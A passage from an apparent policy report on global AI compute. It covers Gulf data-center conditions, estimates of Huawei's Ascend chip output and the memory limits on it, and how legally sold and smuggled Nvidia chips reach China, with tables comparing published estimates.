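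One objection is that faster permits in Germany or South Korea would not create more chips. While chips are scarce, a new site abroad may take hardware that would otherwise have gone to Texas. Europe 2031 explicitly assumes this. In its scenario where Europe adopts an ambitious policy, Europe's share rises to 15% in 2031, while the American share falls by about 9 percentage points and China's by only 1.5. On those numbers, most of Europe's gain would come from the United States, and the alliance's lead over China would change little.

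### CNAS's conditions for Gulf projects

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also supports building data centers in the Gulf, but with conditions. Its *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends keeping the most advanced AI training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful clusters to other partners. It also calls for safeguards to stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute and to keep China from gaining militarily useful access.

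CNAS argues that Washington can demand security standards from countries that want large numbers of advanced chips, because they have no good alternative to American suppliers. It expects this advantage to fade once China can export advanced systems at scale. It favors safeguards such as location verification built into the chips. For the most sensitive training outside the United States, it would rely only on Australia and the UK, and suggests a remote Australian site modeled on Pine Gap, the joint US-Australian intelligence base.

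On current numbers, the Gulf looks unlikely to overtake the United States in AI compute. CNAS reports that the UAE deal would allow imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year. If these were B300s, they would add 1.15 million H100e, about 5% of what the United States probably received in the year to September 2026. If they were Rubins, they would add a fifth of the US amount. CNAS's concern about the Gulf overtaking the United States makes more sense for a single site, since a finished 5-gigawatt campus would have four times the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center today. A Chinese developer could train a model on a small fraction of such a campus, so the case for controlling access doesn't depend on how much compute the Gulf has in total.

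CNAS acknowledges that strict conditions may lead partners to look for other suppliers. The conditions would also be harder to enforce if the UAE spreads its data centers over many hardened sites, since inspectors would have more places to visit and more shipments to trace.

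## Chips China makes itself

Chinese chip designers can't yet meet demand at home, let alone supply other countries. Huawei, the largest of them, produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, according to Epoch AI. Other estimates of Huawei's output that year go as low as the US Commerce Department's 200,000. The estimates differ this much because analysts have to infer Huawei's production from the parts it could get, some of which reached China illegally.

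### The scarcest part sets the limit

Epoch AI checks chip sales against the supply of processors, memory and packaging, and the same method can estimate Huawei's output. The calculation starts with processor dies, the pieces of silicon that factories cut from a wafer. The yield is the share of them that works:

Good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

Chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity, × packaging yield

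This example assumes that Huawei makes only Ascend 910Cs in 2026, using Chinese parts. Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. Each die measures about 665 square millimeters, so a standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 80. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites yields of 5 to 20% for Ascend chips, and the calculation below uses 18%. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, forecasts that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, and the calculation uses that figure. The wafer supply and packaging capacity are round numbers chosen for the example.

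| Input | Calculation | 910Cs it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 10,000 wafers a month × 12 × 80 dies × 18% ÷ 2 | 864,000 |
| Memory | 2 million stacks ÷ 8 | 250,000 |
| Packaging | assumed | 1,000,000 |

Memory limits production to 250,000 chips. If a fifth of them fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has 200,000 working chips, or about 160,000 H100e. Doubling the number of wafers would not raise that total. Ten times as much memory would, but only until the dies ran out at 864,000.

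### Where the dies come from

Many of Huawei's dies came from TSMC, despite export controls. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and how these turned out to match the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100e.

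In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A Bloomberg report on Huawei's plan to double its output in 2026, reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, gives projections that already include dies in inventory, so adding the TSMC stock to them would count it twice.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to replace TSMC. It makes 7-nanometer-class chips, a generation TSMC first mass-produced in 2018. SMIC makes them without extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer circuits, by repeating steps on older machines. This adds cost and lowers throughput. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, versus about three at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer started after April would not yield finished chips until the following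 year.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month for chips at 7 nanometers or better by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to expand fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone processors and other designers' chips use some of this capacity. Huawei is also adding its own factories, which could eventually outproduce SMIC's comparable lines.

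Yield matters as much as capacity, and it depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects are equally likely everywhere on a wafer, the share of dies without one falls exponentially with area:

Die yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work.

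Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, which would have a yield of about 35%. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies, so it would provide enough good ones for 25 Ascend 950s, while a wafer of Ascend 910C dies would provide enough for 7 910Cs. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer would produce about 12.7 H100e as 950s and only 5.6 H100e as 910Cs.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips in China. Low yields could explain the smaller dies. But switching to smaller dies probably increases the total compute Huawei can make, so the slower chip is not a sign of falling output.

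It was long unclear how many dies SMIC had made for Huawei. In October 2025, IFP pointed out that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Forecasts of Chinese production relied on models of factory capacity. Tom's Hardware has since reported that SMIC makes the 950PR, the first version of the 950, on its newest production line.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

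China also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI's assumptions about how Huawei used this stock allow an estimate of what remained at the start of 2026:

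| Step | Memory stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stock of foreign HBM | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs (4 each) and 610,000 910Cs (8 each), with a fifth lost in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

After packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it assumes smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips and left more of the stock unused. It bases the smuggling estimate on unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors, converted to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Either way, it expects the stock to run out by the end of 2026.

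After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only in December 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year would give.

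AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecasts that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield. That chip figure is correct only if the 7 million "dies" are finished stacks (7 million × 70% ÷ 8 = 612,500). Each stack contains eight or more memory dies, so 7 million individual dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips.

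Recent reports suggest that Chinese HBM is still scarce. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. According to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early December to supply their own HBM, which it would have little reason to do if it had enough.

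Huawei has partly avoided China's HBM shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need standard HBM. Epoch AI believes it uses something closer to the slower, low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei calls this memory its own type of HBM, which could mislead analysts into thinking the shortage is nearly over.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by matching each chip model to the memory available for it. The H100e figures below are based on Epoch AI's chip counts.

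| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | – | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

SMIC could probably make enough dies for all of these. At the yields calculated earlier, and with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, they would take about 11,000 wafers a month, or about half the lower estimate of SMIC's capacity.

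Half of the total depends on the 950PR, and its 750,000 units are a production target reported by Tom's Hardware, which expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The 2025 revenue works out to about $9,400 per chip. At that average, $12 billion would mean about 1.3 million chips in 2026, slightly below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. This is only a rough check, because the mix of models has changed and the 950PR's price has reportedly risen by about 20%.

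The next table compares Epoch AI's estimate with earlier forecasts for the same year. It converts the forecasts to H100e by counting each 910C as about 0.8 H100e and each 950 as about 0.5, and by multiplying IFP's B300e figures by 3.8.

| Estimate for 2026 | Output | H100e | Published comparison | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (September 2026) | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | Under 4% of Nvidia | Half the chips avoid HBM; foreign stock runs out |
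| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 1.3 million | 4% of Nvidia (5% in 2025) | Twice the median case |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | 650,000 | Under 3% of Nvidia | Growth from 400,000 chips in 2025 |
| IFP, high end | 160,000 B300e | 610,000 | 2% of US designers | Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans |
| IFP, low end | 62,000 B300e | 240,000 | 1% of US designers | SemiAnalysis's memory forecast |
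| Patel and colleagues, memory-limited | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–240,000 | – | Only CXMT's HBM, no smuggling |
| Patel and colleagues, enough memory for every die | over 5 million 910Cs | about 4 million | – | All of China's advanced die capacity goes to Ascend chips |

The percentages don't all have the same denominator. Epoch AI and McGuire compare Huawei with Nvidia alone, while IFP compares it with all American designers. Nvidia sells a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so Epoch AI's figure of just under 4% would be a little over 2% of the world's output.

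McGuire's 5% and 4% come from a case meant to be generous to Huawei. It assumes 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire calls double the highest public estimates. But Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Epoch AI now also uses 800,000 for 2025, so the high case turned out to be about right for that year. Its 2 million chips for 2026 are still well above Epoch AI's estimate.

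The memory-limited forecast now looks too low, because counting scarce parts works well only while the chip design stays the same. Patel and colleagues considered slower kinds of memory but judged them unsuitable for leading language models, so they did not expect a chip like the 950PR to make up half of production.

Even without a memory shortage, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia. In their other case, which assumes memory for every die, Huawei would produce 4 million H100e, about 17% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

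### Other Chinese designers and the Sugon 8000

Several other Chinese companies design accelerators. ChinaTalk added up their cumulative sales in April 2026, although some of its figures go only to mid-2025.

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
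| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

The other designers sold almost as many chips as Huawei but accounted for less than a quarter of the compute. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for the total. The range is wide mostly because the speed of some chips is uncertain. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Huawei alone will make about as much compute that year as ChinaTalk estimates all these companies had sold.

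Including the smaller designers in the 2026 estimates requires another assumption, about how much compute they supply relative to Huawei. They supplied 29% as much according to ChinaTalk's figures, while IFP uses an estimate of 50% from the research firm Bernstein. Adding 29% to 50% to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei gives China a total of 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e for the year. But the smaller companies can't grow independently of Huawei, because many of them need the same scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals expand.

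Some of China's own chips are in the Sugon 8000, a new cluster in the central city of Zhengzhou. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, describes it as the country's first entirely homegrown cluster of 100,000 cards, the boards that carry accelerators. It had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. The cards would provide about 17,000 H100e if their chips had Hygon's average speed, or about 80,000, roughly the same as Huawei's campus at Horinger, if they were 910Cs. The cluster shows that Chinese suppliers can equip a large site, but it doesn't add to the national total, because its chips are already counted in the designers' output.

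Li also reports that the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for AI-generated text if it did nothing else. If so, 10 to 20 such clusters could meet all of that demand. Chinese factories could make enough chips for that many, but this estimate leaves out training, experiments and future growth in demand.

### Is China close behind?

Some industry leaders have said that China is close to catching up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was lobbying for permission to sell more chips in China, said in 2025, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("The head of Huawei"). That month Huawei also moved up its schedule for the training version of its next chip by nine months.

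Comparing the best chip on each side gives some evidence for this view. Blablová and Rahman found that the leading Western chip was about ten times as fast as the leading Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast in 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. They also found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. The BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, was reportedly the fastest chip on the market for a short time in 2022.

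Such comparisons don't account for how many chips can be made. Biren never made the BR100 in large quantities, because export controls cut off its supply of wafers from TSMC, so the chip added little to China's compute despite its speed.

Xu's claim concerns sales in China, where Nvidia was barely competing. Huang told an interviewer in 2026 that Nvidia's share there had "dropped to zero," and blamed US export policy. With so little competition from Nvidia, Huawei could lead the Chinese market even if its output were small and not growing. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

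Production figures give a mixed answer.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei relative to Nvidia, by number of chips | 18% | 25% |
| Huawei relative to Nvidia, by H100e | about 7% | under 4% |

Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in the number of chips but falling further behind in compute, because Nvidia's average chip is getting faster while Huawei's is getting slower. Huawei's 2025 output had roughly 7% of the compute of Nvidia's. This estimate uses Patel and colleagues' split of Huawei's output between 910Bs and 910Cs, which gives about 570,000 H100e, and assumes that Nvidia supplied about 8 million of the roughly 13 million H100e sold worldwide that year.

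Huawei's position in 2026 is somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips together have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6% of Nvidia's output, based on Epoch AI's figures.

Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. In 2028 this comes to just under 1 million H100e, or about 1% of Nvidia's output, up from about 0.5% in 2026. The figure of nearly 4% for 2026 is not comparable because it also includes 950PRs and chips with foreign memory.

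Epoch AI breaks the gap into two factors:

Nvidia's lead in compute = its lead in usable memory × its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory

2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's newer chips offset most of the gain by doing much more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Measured by bandwidth, the lead shrinks from 71 to 32. The 2028 estimate is sensitive to the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip, while early reports gave 1 terabyte. If each chip needs more memory, Nvidia can make fewer from the same supply.

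The strongest argument for faster Chinese growth is that CXMT could switch more of its factories to HBM. Patel and colleagues think it could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its wafer capacity, once it has the right tools. Twenty million stacks would supply 2.5 million 910Cs, or about 2 million H100e. That would be more than twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026 but only 9% of Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues believe well-designed export controls on those tools could slow the switch considerably.

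Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI assumes that in 2030 China will make 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and that Huawei's chips will keep doubling in speed with each generation. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, up to 20 times its 2026 output. Even so, Nvidia's projected output for 2028 is about seven times as large.

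## Nvidia chips inside China

Nvidia chips probably supplied slightly more than half of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies bought some of them legally, and smugglers brought in the rest. The table gives a rough estimate for each route and excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Route | Period | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales of A100s, A800s and H800s | to late 2023 | 150,000–300,000 |
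| Legal sales of H20s | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 2024–2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Licensed H200s | 2026 | probably under 100,000 |

### Legal sales up to the H20

Until November 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy first the A100 and then the A800 and H800. The A800 had the same 8-bit speed as the A100, and the H800 the same as the H100, so the H100e unit does not reflect their slower chip-to-chip links. An A800 counts as about 0.3 H100e and an H800 as 1.0.

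The estimate for these early chips comes from subtracting other chips from China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Subtracting about 700,000 for Huawei's chips and 220,000 for H20s leaves about 280,000. Epoch AI's count by owner gives Chinese companies just over 1 million H100e, which would leave closer to 150,000.

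The H20 is better documented. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a license to export them in April 2025. Those imports amount to 220,000 H100e, or about 1.5 million chips at 0.15 H100e each. That implies a price of about $12,000 per chip, which fits the reported range of $10,000 to $13,000. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips are equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s. The H20s therefore add little to China's training capacity but a lot to its capacity for generating text.

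Chinese buyers had good reason to stockpile before each deadline. Epoch AI's totals don't separate stockpiling from ordinary purchases, so adding a reported rush order to the totals would count those chips twice.

Nvidia sold few H20s in China after the United States dropped its ban on them in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, and that the U.S. government had not yet published a rule for its 15% share of the proceeds. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, or roughly 4,000 chips, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. By then, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20.

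### How many H200s arrived

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, total sales could reach 890,000 chips, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. By May, it had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

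The two governments' conditions conflicted. The newsletter AI Central explains that Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. Every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission. Beijing later allowed some imports, but the numbers stayed small.

| Date (2026) | What officials, companies or news reports said |
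|---|---|
| April | Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China |
| Mid-July | A "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each |
| November 6 | Several large internet companies had about 10,000 each; about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong |
| November 17 | Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25 and had stopped shipping |

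The July statement comes from Kessler's testimony to Congress, which Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The August figures come from Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which repeats reporting by the *Financial Times*. The November 6 figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that cites anonymous sources.

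The sales figure gives a rough upper limit on arrivals, since $2.4 billion would buy 75,000 to 96,000 H200s at $25,000 to $32,000 each. Some of these may have stopped in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means three to six, their deliveries total 30,000 to 60,000 chips. AsiaOne also mentions small quantities that arrived through intermediaries.

Far more chips are in Hong Kong. At 1.0 H100e each, 600,000 H200s equal more than two thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, but they are not installed capacity. Most were probably unsold, since all 600,000 would have cost about $15 billion at $25,000 each. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware reports that the city lacks the power to run them. The servers alone would need about 765 megawatts, more than four times the IT power of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

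Beijing held back imports even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a concern that H200s would make the country's AI development depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time. In July, officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. They wanted companies to train models on the H200s and run the finished models on Chinese chips.

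Nvidia added a second obstacle in November by halting shipments. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that shipments had ended and that there were no current plans for more. The company also left them out of its sales forecast. Her statement is stronger evidence than the forecast, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no data center compute revenue from China for the following quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

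Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 12, and he returned to the post on November 23. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) suggests that Nvidia may now follow US security policy more closely. The halt still appeared to be in place in early December. If Nvidia resumes sales, the chips will still need Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

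Weaker Nvidia chips could become a larger source of compute than the H200. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card were as fast as an H20, the orders would add about 450,000 H100e. However, few of the cards may be delivered, as happened with H20 orders.

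### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end and more than half at the high end.

The estimate combines two models. One follows chips as they leave legal supply chains, a stage Epoch AI calls diversion. The other measures sales of smuggled chips inside China. Since nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, the two models should give similar totals.

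The diversion model starts from 12 cases in US indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute:

- US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that these held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.
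- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e, but no public evidence shows where they went, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

The model then adjusts for chips that never arrived and for cases that nobody discovered:

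Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 H100e reached China, and investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, the total smuggled into China would be about 560,000 H100e. The total would be 1.4 million if they detect 10% and about 180,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

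The detection rate matters most, but there is little evidence of what it is. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud for its middle value of 25%. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

The resale model estimates the size of the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors advertise openly. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. The calculation is:

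Smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggling that goes through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through them. With 75 vendors selling 1,500 chips each, the total number of smuggled chips would be about 137,000. For the 2025 H20 ban period, Epoch AI allows for larger vendors because the *Financial Times* found that one had sold almost $400 million worth of chips. The resale model gives 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

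Epoch AI combines the models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated. But some cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both models depend on what journalists happened to find, so the true uncertainty range is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

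### Other smuggling estimates

Epoch AI's report compares its results with two earlier estimates, one from a 2025 study for CNAS by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist and one from ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
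| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk | both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ more in total compute than in the number of chips, because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% for CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does, partly because the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most sought-after smuggled chip and the easiest to find.

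The agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on CNAS's. An error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors could therefore affect all three.

Documented shipments cover only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, bundled into larger contracts, in about six months. This evidence proves that the routes exist, but not how much compute passes through them.

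Prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

### Why trade records disagree

Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that is independent of news reports and prosecutions. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. If the difference were all AI servers, it would amount to about 100,000 H100e for servers with H200s, or 150,000 for servers with B300s. That is 15 to 22% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in those years.

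Such gaps can also arise without any crime. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporting countries usually record the place to which they ship. If a company makes an ordinary server in Taiwan, ships it to a warehouse in Malaysia and later sends it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report, that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. They attribute the mismatch to this difference in rules.

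A server assembled in Malaysia could explain the Malaysian gap, but the one in this example can't, because China would list it under Taiwan. If an assembler in Malaysia ships a server to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The Epoch AI analysis therefore describes the trade data as "consistent with" smuggling. The product code adds more doubt because it also covers ordinary servers.

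Nanos and colleagues use prices to narrow down what was in the shipments. China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, after a steep rise in 2026. An eight-chip H200 server cost $400,000 to $500,000 in 2025 and an H20 server about $150,000, according to IFP. The high average is hard to explain unless many of the servers contained restricted chips. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, because they had to travel through the United States.

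SemiAnalysis estimates the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it were AI servers, it would amount to 340,000 to 500,000 H100e, which suggests that smuggling continued at about the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

SemiAnalysis also claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the server power ratings used earlier, that would be 1.2 million H100e if they were all H200s, or 1.8 million if they were all B300s. This is two to three times Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Another 11 months at the 2025 pace would bring it to about 1.1 million.

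The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is harder to check than the trade data because much of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private. SemiAnalysis says suppliers have consistently shipped more Nvidia chips than it can find in data centers outside China, but chips in small or unreported data centers, or still waiting for installation, would also appear to be missing. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest share of the diverted chips comes through re-exports from the United States, which would not appear in the Southeast Asian records.

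### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has argued for years that it should be allowed to compete in China. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has estimated the market could be worth $50 billion a year. Before the 2022 controls, China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in autumn 2026 was less than 3% of the $89.0 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the previous quarter.

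Nvidia inspects some customers, but inspections have not always stopped diversion. One broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled to China.

Nvidia became more cautious in November 2026 and created a board committee for national security, export controls and trade risk. The committee's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was causing "major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

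### How far licensing could move the ratio

In October 2025, IFP modeled how US export policy could affect the compute each country gained in 2026. At the time, the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the B300's speed at about half its price. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one of B300s.

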